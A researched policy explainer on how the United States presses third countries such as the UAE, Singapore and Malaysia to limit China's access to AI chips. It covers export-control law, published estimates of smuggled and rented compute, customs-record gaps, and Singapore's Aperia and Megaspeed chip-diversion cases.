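# Pressure on third countries that host or supply a rival's AI compute

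## How a rival's AI project comes to depend on third countries

A government can try to slow a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) programme by pressing third countries to limit the rival's access to computing power, or "compute". These countries sell the rival chips or chipmaking machines, let chips through their ports, or rent data centres to the rival's companies. In nearly all the recent cases, the United States applies the pressure and China is the target. The third countries include the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Singapore, Malaysia and the Netherlands.

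### What the project needs, and what it can buy abroad

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is the easiest of these for a government to control. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold and an inspector can count. A large cluster is also hard to hide because it draws so much power, and only a handful of firms can make the best chips. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, and some specialised systems do well with little compute. But a frontier project, one that aims at the most capable general models, needs thousands of AI chips working together in a data centre.

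Each AI chip depends on a long supply chain that no country covers alone. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists its parts: the logic chip that does the arithmetic, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supplies it with data, design software, machines for printing and etching circuits, specialised chemicals, and the packaging that joins the memory to the logic chip. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, South Korean firms make most of the HBM, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

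A country that lacks some of these steps can import finished chips, or import machines and memory and make chips at home. Its companies can also rent chips in someone else's data centre and use them over a network, which is known as remote access. A company that rents abroad also gets the use of land and buildings, which cannot be moved, and electricity, which cannot be sent far.

China increasingly makes its own AI chips, and the research firm TrendForce projects that domestic products will take 50 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. That figure overstates China's independence, because a domestic chip can involve a good deal of foreign work. The Chinese company Huawei used design firms as go-betweens to get its Ascend AI chips fabricated at TSMC, the Congressional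 Research Service notes, and some experts regard high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a key chokepoint for Ascend production. Making chips at home shifts China's dependence from countries that handle finished chips to those that sell memory, machines and fabrication.

### Transit, host and supplier states

A transit state is a country that chips pass through on their way to the rival. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with exporting AI chips to China through a California company, ALX Solutions. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, prosecutors allege that the company shipped chips to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, named the forwarders as the final customers, and received payment from China and Hong Kong. If the allegations are right, Singapore and Malaysia were transit states, and the shipments were also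 a case of diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a buyer or country other than the declared one. Transshipment, which means moving goods through an intermediate port, is in itself ordinary and often lawful.

A host state is a country with data centres that serve the rival. If a Malaysian company fills a building with Nvidia chips and rents them to a Chinese AI developer, Malaysia is a host state. The developer uses the chips without owning them or bringing them into China.

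A supplier state is home to firms that make chips, memory or chipmaking machines. The Netherlands is the clearest example, because of ASML.

The labels describe a country's role in one flow, and a country may have several roles at once. Each role calls for a different request. Washington can ask a transit state for customs checks and a host state for rules on who may rent compute. It wants a supplier state to refuse export licences, which means that country's own manufacturers lose sales.

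### How US law follows a chip abroad

Unlike most export laws, the US Export Administration Regulations still apply after goods leave the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces them, applies them to "All U.S. origin items wherever located". An American-made server in a Dubai warehouse therefore stays under US rules long after its sale. Shipping it from Dubai to another foreign country, which BIS calls a "reexport", may require a US licence. Handing it to another company inside the UAE, an in-country transfer, may also require one.

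Since factories outside the United States make most AI chips, BIS relies on a further claim, the foreign direct product rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) set out two ways in which a foreign-made chip can fall under US jurisdiction:

- The chip is itself the direct product of specified US technology or software.
- The chip comes from a foreign plant, and either the plant or a "major component" of it is the direct product of such technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, testing equipment included.

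Few advanced chip plants run without American tools, so the second test covers most of the world's AI chips, including those that never enter the United States. The 2024 text of the rule for AI chips also had a destination test, which was met if the seller knew that the chip was going to certain listed countries, or to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.

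An item that falls under the regulations does not always need a licence. That depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. For example, a distributor might have wanted to send an Nvidia chip, fabricated by TSMC in Taiwan, to Malaysia in the summer of 2026. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS was then enforcing the licence requirement for three groups of countries, none of which included Malaysia, and for companies anywhere whose parent was from China or another D:5 country. A sale to a genuine Malaysian buyer would therefore ordinarily have gone ahead without a licence, but a sale to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary would have needed one. The requirement for such subsidiaries dates from November 2023, and BIS restated it in May 2026 because exporters had become confused about it, according to the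 legal note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The Malaysian buyer would also have needed a licence to re-export the chip to China.

Renting was the murky case, since a rental moves no goods. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, by 369 votes to 22, that would place remote access expressly under export law. BIS acted by regulation in November, with a rule meant to stop companies from getting round the controls through "data centers in third countries", as its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), put it. ("Super intelligence" is the term the US government has adopted for AI in general.)

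All this gives Washington broad legal authority that is harder to enforce in practice. An exporter's liability depends largely on what it knew about the end use, which partly protects careless sellers. American officials need the local government's consent to enter a foreign warehouse, and local customs officers decide which crates to open. Even in the UAE, where BIS keeps an export control officer, it works with the Emirati authorities. These limits are the basic reason Washington presses governments as well as prosecuting smugglers.

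The controls have changed almost every year. In October 2022 BIS required licences for exports to China of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of certain machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia then made slightly weaker versions for the Chinese market. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the controls to those versions, to more countries and to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. In December 2024 it added HBM and widened the foreign direct product rule to cover chipmaking machines. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system, with 18 favoured partners and limits on compute for most other countries, but the new Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Direct sales to China then became easier. In August 2025 BIS approved sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had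 weakened for China, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes as the company's second-best AI chip. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial for H200-class chips with case-by-case review. In July BIS allowed the UAE government and approved firms there to obtain AI chips without a licence. Its November rule on rented chips also added licence requirements for five more countries and formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

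By late 2026, Washington was willing to consider selling China a good chip directly while tightening the rules on neighbouring countries. The two policies are fairly consistent, because licensed sales stop at the H200 class and come with conditions such as independent testing and customer screening. Third-country routes therefore matter most for better chips, and for buyers who could not get a licence or would not accept its terms.

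### Denial, coercion and buying cooperation

When the United States refuses to license the export of an H100 to a buyer in Shanghai, it denies the chip to its rival without needing any third government to act.

Coercion begins when Washington makes a demand of a third country and backs it with a threat. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, is unusually open about this. It warns "countries that tolerate evasion" that they may face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower standing in the US export control system. Washington may pair the threat with an offer that makes it easier to comply.

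Buying cooperation means offering a third country something it did not have before, where the only penalty for declining is going without it. The July 2026 rule for the UAE seems to be an example. It gave Emirati government agencies and approved companies access to AI chips without a licence and moved the country to a more favoured group under the regulations. The rule cites the UAE's commitment to effective export controls. It also requires two UAE-based AI companies to become US companies by April 6, 2027, or reapply to keep their approved status.

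Whether a state is coercing a third country or buying its cooperation depends on the baseline, meaning what the country would have had if nobody had asked it for anything. When the state applying the pressure also controls the supply of chips, it sets that baseline itself, so "do this and you may have chips" and "refuse and you will have none" describe the same policy. In early 2023 the published chip controls covered China and Macau but not the UAE. The October 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to the UAE, formally with a presumption that BIS would approve applications. The July rule was a gift compared with the UAE's position in June 2026, but much of it only restored what the UAE had in early 2023, before Washington took it away. The UAE did also gain easier access to military goods.

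Supplier states face a similar ambiguity. When BIS widened the foreign direct product rule in December 2024, it exempted countries whose policies aligned with American ones. A government could keep licensing its own firms by writing matching controls, or risk having Washington do it. An ally could reasonably see this as a courtesy or a threat. The most useful test in any particular case is whether ignoring the request would have left the country worse off than before anyone asked. If so, the request was coercive, however politely it was made.

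### Why a state would want to slow a rival at all

The official American reasons for the controls are military and commercial. BIS has cited weapons development, surveillance and AI models that could help China overtake the US armed forces, and US policy has also aimed to keep an American lead in chips and AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a more drastic case in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that if a state racing towards superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) loses control of its system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain power its rivals cannot resist. Either way the rivals' survival is at stake, so they have grounds to disable the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A reader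 who accepts both halves of the argument will value delay for its own sake. If a reader doubts that superintelligence is near, or that it would be so decisive, ordinary military and economic benefits have to justify slowing China, and quarrels with friendly countries weigh more heavily against it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* sets out a ladder of measures against a rival's AI project, from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. The ladder doesn't include economic or diplomatic pressure, and the paper doesn't propose export controls as a way to hold China back. Its chapter on chips is about terrorists and small pariah states, and even suggests encouraging China to guard its own chips, though its example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes chips to China. Using the paper to justify pressure on third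 countries therefore extends its argument.

On a fuller escalation ladder, such pressure would sit below sabotage and attack, because it destroys nothing on the rival's territory, kills nobody, and can easily be withdrawn by the government that applied it. It is harder to say whether it belongs above or below espionage, which is hostile but takes no compute away. This milder approach is also slower. Closing a smuggling route stops future shipments but leaves every chip already in China running. Rented compute is the exception, because a data centre can cut off a tenant at once.

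Even mild measures such as export controls can provoke retaliation. China has answered American chip controls by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets, which manufacturers elsewhere need. The Congressional Research Service reports that in July 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security dropped its new licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing the magnets for American firms.

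## How much compute reaches China through third countries

Nobody publishes a count of the compute that China obtains through third countries. Independent researchers have made estimates, but most cover either smuggled chips or rented ones, and the two are easy to confuse. One prominent estimate is 660,000 smuggled chips, and a low estimate is 670,000 rented chips.

Both figures are in H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit that lets researchers add up different chips. One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit calculations per second. An older Nvidia A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a newer B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5 H100s. The unit ignores memory, so it understates the usefulness of chips such as the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has the memory to run trained models well.

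### Smuggled chips, rented chips and chips made abroad

Smuggled chips enter China in breach of US export controls. Chinese companies also rent chips that stay abroad, which US law generally allowed until the November 2026 rule. The published totals for smuggled and rented chips probably overstate what third countries contribute, because smugglers can ship chips directly from the United States and Chinese companies can also rent them from American data centres.

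Figures for China's domestic production tend to include a third route, chips that foreign factories make for Chinese designers such as Huawei. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by analyst Aqib Zakaria, counts about 904,000 H100e of domestic Chinese compute. Huawei's Ascend chips make up roughly 700,000 of that, and the tally doesn't separate those made in Taiwan from those made in China.

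### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain somewhere, and somebody in China has to buy or receive it. Epoch AI estimates the flow at each of these points and combines the results.

Epoch AI compiled allegations of chip diversion from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of that compute. One involves diverted Supermicro servers (about 141,000 H100e), and the other involves chips apparently missing from the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (about 111,000 H100e). The other ten cases are much smaller, and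 include the ALX Solutions shipments (about 1,600 H100e) and a case involving one college student and six chips.

Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. US prosecutors say that $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers went to a front company. In the indictment, they explicitly say that only $510 million worth reached China, but suggest elsewhere that at least half of the servers did. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of them arrived. For Megaspeed, it assumes that between none and all of the 50,000 missing chips did. It also lowers its estimate for the whole list by about a fifth to allow for mistaken reports.

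Epoch AI also has to guess how much smuggling has gone undetected. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists have found about 25 percent of the total, which would make the true total four times the known one. The 90 percent range for that share is 10 to 80 percent, though a footnote puts the top at 60. Epoch drew on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (about 33 percent). It expects a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

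A rough version of the calculation shows how much the result depends on that guess. The middle column below divides the 282,000 H100e by the detection rate. The right-hand column does the same with 153,000 H100e, which is three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the others, minus a fifth of that total.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if every allegation is right | Total after discounting the allegations |
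|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 1.1 million H100e | 610,000 H100e |
| 80% | 350,000 H100e | 190,000 H100e |

Epoch AI estimates diversion more rigorously, using a Monte Carlo simulation that repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input. Its median estimate is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, which is close to the right-hand column. Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, so better evidence about the known cases would narrow the range only a little.

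Applying one detection rate to the whole list is also awkward, because two cases make up most of the compute on it, and Supermicro's alone accounts for half. Big schemes may be easier to find than small ones, in which case less compute has gone undetected than the calculation implies. But there may also be another scheme the size of Supermicro's that nobody has found.

On the resale side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors selling smuggled chips in China by the number of chips each one sells. The vendor counts come from journalists. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and widens it to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting.

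Sales per vendor are much less certain. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. Epoch AI's usual range is 204 to 12,000 chips a year per vendor. If 75 vendors sold 1,600 chips each, both near the middle of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, the total would be 120,000 a year. The low ends of both ranges (38 vendors selling 204 each) give a total below 8,000, and the high ends (150 vendors selling 12,000 each) give 1.8 million. Epoch AI's model lets sales vary between vendors, which makes those extremes unlikely, but its estimate still has a long upper tail.

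Two adjustments then raise the resale total. Epoch AI allows for much larger vendors from April to July 2025, when Washington was blocking sales of the H20 and Chinese buyers had more reason to turn to smugglers. The Financial Times had reported that one vendor, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. Epoch AI also assumes that about 18 percent of smuggled chips bypass the vendors because the final user arranges the import. The resulting resale estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

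Finally, Epoch AI averages the two simulations, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The result is 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is closer to the resale figure, despite that figure's lower weight, because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging random draws from such distributions raises the median.

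Averaging also narrows the range, which is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates are independent, but they probably aren't fully independent. Five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and the Financial Times described Supermicro servers as popular on the black market, so both figures may include some of the same chips. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published range.

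Epoch AI puts the 660,000 H100e of smuggled compute at roughly a third of China's total and 3 percent of the world's. That total for China excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk attributes about a million H100e to renting, and including them would lower the smuggled share to a little under a quarter.

### How independent the smuggling estimates are

Two earlier estimates are lower than Epoch AI's, although the ranges overlap heavily. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The report models two smuggling methods. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set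 up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk from server or chip makers, and send some of the chips on to China.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Going by the quantities that some sellers gave, around 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024. That is roughly similar to the model's result, but sellers can list any quantity they like, and CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable.

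ChinaTalk extended the count through 2025. The table gives medians in H100e, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | no estimate | no estimate |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

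The first row is Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS model into H100 equivalents (H100e). About a third of the smuggled chips in that model are older A100s, so the total of about 140,000 chips equals only 103,000 H100e. ChinaTalk counted each chip as a full H100, which adds nearly 40,000 H100e to its total for the two years.

The three estimates share many inputs. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and built its 2025 simulation along similar lines. Epoch AI also took its 2024 vendor count and its usual range of sales per vendor from CNAS. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. Their rough agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since an error in the CNAS assumptions would also affect the other two.

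Epoch AI's list of diversion cases is the most independent part of the evidence, but a single new case can change any of these estimates. ChinaTalk estimated 240,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 before the Supermicro news broke, and raised its estimate to 312,000 afterwards.

For these reasons, the trend is a bit more reliable than the estimated totals. In Epoch AI's figures, the number of smuggled chips rose by about two thirds between 2024 and 2025, from 169,000 to 280,000, while the compute they provided tripled because smugglers had moved on to Blackwell chips. It is unclear whether the growth continued into 2026, because the United States has since broken up several large smuggling operations and loosened some of its controls on direct sales.

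### What customs records add

Customs records offer a check that doesn't depend on vendors or indictments. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

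Smuggling would produce this pattern. An exporter in Malaysia has a reason to hide AI servers from customs, but the buyer has less reason to hide them on arrival because selling such chips isn't illegal in China. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that Malaysian officials caught one such shipment, which had been declared as electric components before re-export to another Asian country. If the shipment had got through, Malaysia would have recorded components and the destination might have recorded servers.

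Mismatched records are common in ordinary trade too. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods and exporters don't, but that could not explain a sixfold gap. Routing might explain more of it. If a server goes from Malaysia to China through Hong Kong, Malaysia may list Hong Kong as the destination while China lists Malaysia as the origin, even though both declarations are honest. Customs categories are also broad. The main heading for computers, 8471, covers laptops as well as AI servers, and even a separate category for servers would not show which chips they contain.

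The gap is good evidence that something is wrong with the records, and weaker evidence of large-scale smuggling. It can't show that any particular server contained a controlled chip. It could also understate the smuggling by a lot, because a shipment mislabeled at both ends leaves no gap.

If the whole $3.2 billion difference were smuggled AI servers, it would amount to around 180,000 to 210,000 H100e at the prices in Epoch AI's Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. Black-market prices can be one and a half to two times as high, which would reduce the figure to about 90,000 to 140,000. Either amount fits within Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 and should not be added to it, because the estimate already includes chips that may have left through Malaysia.

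C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, instead looked for individual shipments. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts.

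This evidence is stronger for individual chips but much weaker for the total. The 50 shipments are worth less than half a percent of the gap between the Malaysian and Chinese records. The larger estimates could still be right, because C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and competent smugglers omit those names.

Import figures for a third country are even harder to interpret. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of those machines may have gone on to China, and others into Malaysian data centres. The export figures would look the same whether Malaysia was a transit state or a host state.

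Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself. The estimate counts chips in the country where they end up, so a server in Malaysia counts as Malaysian compute even if only a Chinese company uses it.

### Rented compute

Chinese companies have rented compute in third countries for years. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese customers Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Chinese companies also rent from less familiar operators in Asia. TechSpot quotes a Singapore-based data centre executive who called the arrangement "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who want the best hardware while staying within the law.

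*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several Chinese companies that have obtained compute through third countries. In December 2025 Tencent, the owner of WeChat, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

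ByteDance seems to be the largest of these tenants. The American company Oracle runs a cluster for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, which ChinaTalk treats as the biggest variable in the rental estimate. ByteDance has also worked with Nvidia through a company called Aolani Cloud.

Tencent's and INF Tech's are the only deals described here with a chip count. Together they amount to about 43,000 H100e, a small fraction of any published total, so the totals depend mostly on researchers' assumptions about the larger clusters.

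The widest published range is in King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post on the newsletter The Substrate. It runs from 670,000 to about 9 million H100e. The low end adds up what journalists and companies have reported about Chinese rentals. The high end comes from subtraction:

- Chip designers sold about 20 million H100e worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025.
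- Taking out sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million.
- Taking out the compute that cloud companies set aside for leading US AI developers leaves about 11 million.
- A closer look at the smaller buyers brings the figure down to about 9 million.

The upper bound is the amount that anyone in the world could rent. China could be using all of it only if no other commercial customer were using any, so it is a poor guide to actual Chinese use. King thinks the true figure is probably around 670,000 if the reports are accurate. But the low end misses any unreported deals, and it may include capacity that was still under construction, since King writes that China "is renting, or will be renting" compute in Malaysia.

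For ChinaTalk's estimate, Zakaria assigned a range of sizes to each known cluster in Southeast Asia, added ranges for data centres elsewhere in Asia, in Europe and in the United States, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered clusters. The median is about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That would make renting the largest single source of Chinese compute, ahead of domestic production. The multiplier serves the same purpose as the detection rate in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, and has just as little evidence behind it.

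The range is wide mainly because cloud providers don't disclose their figures. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would answer. As far as King knows, they don't tell the US government either. The providers may not fully know themselves, because a customer can rent through a shell company or, as Tan points out, spread one large training run across several data centres.

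In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino tried a different check, estimating how much compute Chinese companies would need for the models they train and run. Corvino's total, including rented chips, was about 2.8 million H100e, almost the same as Zakaria's, and the two didn't compare numbers until they had finished. Their agreement makes the total slightly more credible but gives little indication of how much of it is rented. Corvino also concedes that the demand-side method involves more guesswork and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

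Distance from China does not seem to prevent large training runs on rented chips, though ChinaTalk suggests that the delay in sending signals to and from a distant data centre probably rules them out. The chips in a training cluster have to exchange data with one another very quickly, but they don't need a fast connection to the engineers, who can send the training data ahead or carry it. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there, and planned to take the finished models home. The Malaysian government was checking the story when Fortune (2025) covered it. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may well be a bigger obstacle than distance.

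How useful this compute is for frontier training depends heavily on the size of each deal. Tan notes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt an existing frontier model but far too few to train a new one. A million H100 equivalents scattered among dozens of such tenants would be less useful for frontier training than the same amount in a few big clusters, and the published totals don't show how the compute is divided.

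Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute and ChinaTalk's median estimate of rented compute add up to about 1.7 million H100e. By comparison, Epoch AI's figures imply that China had bought legally or made at home roughly 1.2 million by the end of 2025. The sum is very rough, because it includes chips rented in the United States and may count some hardware twice. A server that a cloud company imports into Malaysia belongs in the rental total if it stays there and in the smuggling total if it later goes to China. Zakaria argues that the rental estimate could become much less uncertain if the US government made cloud providers identify and report their Chinese customers. There is no comparable rule that would reveal undetected smuggling.

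## Singapore and Thailand: prosecuting the intermediaries

Much of the public evidence about individual smuggling routes comes from criminal investigations, and several of the largest investigations involve Singapore or Thailand. Singapore has charged five people and six companies under its own fraud and money-laundering laws. Thailand has promised to watch its data centres more closely.

### Billed in Singapore, delivered elsewhere

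Singapore came under suspicion partly because customers with billing addresses there provided 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2024, more than those in any other country except the United States. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI tool that alarmed investors in American technology. US lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter that month, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). They urged the national security adviser to impose strict licensing on countries that would not crack down on shipments to China.

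The 22 percent figure is based on where Nvidia sent its bills. Multinationals often buy through one regional office and have the goods delivered to data centres in other countries. Many customers used their Singapore entities to buy products "destined for the US and the West", an Nvidia spokesperson said in The Star's *Nvidia expected to abide by US export curbs, Singapore laws* (2025). Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament in February 2025 that deliveries to Singapore itself made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Most of those chips went to large companies and the government. Nvidia has since switched to reporting revenue by the location of its direct customers' headquarters, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), so the 22 percent figure is out of date.

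The billing figure is therefore poor evidence of smuggling, but the delivery figure doesn't rule it out. Nvidia took in about $91 billion in the nine months to October 2024, or roughly $30 billion a quarter, so 1 percent could still mean up to $300 million of hardware a quarter. Epoch AI puts the servers in Singapore's main fraud case at about $390 million over more than a year, which would easily fit within that 1 percent. Chips that a Singapore company has delivered straight to Malaysia also never pass through Singapore customs.

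### Why Singapore enforces only its own laws

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers weapons and goods with military uses. Its control list follows four multilateral regimes, including the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods. The American chip controls are unilateral, and Singapore accepts no legal duty to enforce them. Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan argued that any of the world's 200 or so countries could issue such rules, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025). He also wanted to be able to "say the same thing in Beijing and Washington".

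Singapore's government still expects companies there to take into account any foreign controls that apply to them, and its customs service helps American investigators as far as local law permits. More importantly, evading US controls usually involves lying, and some of those lies are crimes in Singapore. An American server maker has to know who will use its machines, so it asks the buyer. If a buyer in Singapore dishonestly names the wrong user, prosecutors can charge the buyer with fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

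This approach makes a case easier to bring because prosecutors can concentrate on what the buyer told the supplier, without having to show that a server reached China. But a conviction might not establish where the servers went. The approach also offers no obvious way to charge a company that moves controlled chips without deceiving anyone in Singapore, unless the shipment breaks some other local law.

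### The Aperia fraud case

On 26 February 2025, Singapore's police and customs officers raided more than 20 locations and arrested nine people, according to *Singapore charges three with fraud in cases reportedly linked to smuggling* (Lim, 2025). Prosecutors charged three of them the next day. Alan Wei was the chief executive of Aperia International, a company that bought servers, and Aaron Woon was its head of sales. The third, a Chinese national named Li Ming, allegedly controlled another buyer, Luxuriate Your Life.

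A few days later, home affairs minister K. Shanmugam described the suspected route at a media conference (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. Shanmugam believed the servers might contain Nvidia chips but did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination, and had asked the American and Malaysian authorities to help find out. He said that the investigation began with an anonymous tip-off and that Washington had made no request. The raids came only weeks after the lawmakers' letter, so American pressure may have affected how seriously officials took the tip, but there is no public evidence that it did.

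By April 2026, investigators in the case had looked into 22 people and companies, and prosecutors had charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). The force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), published in July, gives the fullest account of the allegations. Police allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, the three Aperia executives told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that one of Aperia's companies would be the end user of the servers. Li allegedly told Supermicro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out. Police also barred the sale of a S$55 million (about US$43 million) house, which they say Wei bought partly with S$38 million in criminal proceeds.

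AsiaOne reports that in November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two companies that bought 917 servers from Aperia International. Prosecutors treat the servers as the proceeds of Aperia's fraud, so a buyer who had good reason to suspect their origin could be guilty of money laundering. If each server held eight chips, as AI servers commonly do, the total would be about 7,300, but the police have not said what these servers contained.

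These are all still allegations. Wei pleaded not guilty in July 2026, according to the Ukrainian-language report *Сінгапур висунув нові звинувачення у справі про шахрайство з чіпами Nvidia* (Сизов, 2026). Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or the three server makers of wrongdoing. The police statements allege lies about who would use the servers, but do not allege that any servers reached China. Epoch AI nonetheless includes the case in its list of alleged diversions, with about 10,000 H100s for Aperia and 5,600 for Li.

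### Megaspeed

The allegations against the cloud company Megaspeed, founded in 2023, involve far more chips. According to a press investigation that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, at a cost of at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 processors across Megaspeed's sites.

The gap of 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, because some of the chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia had not checked. But the gap is more than a third of the imports, and a cloud company earns nothing from chips it hasn't installed.

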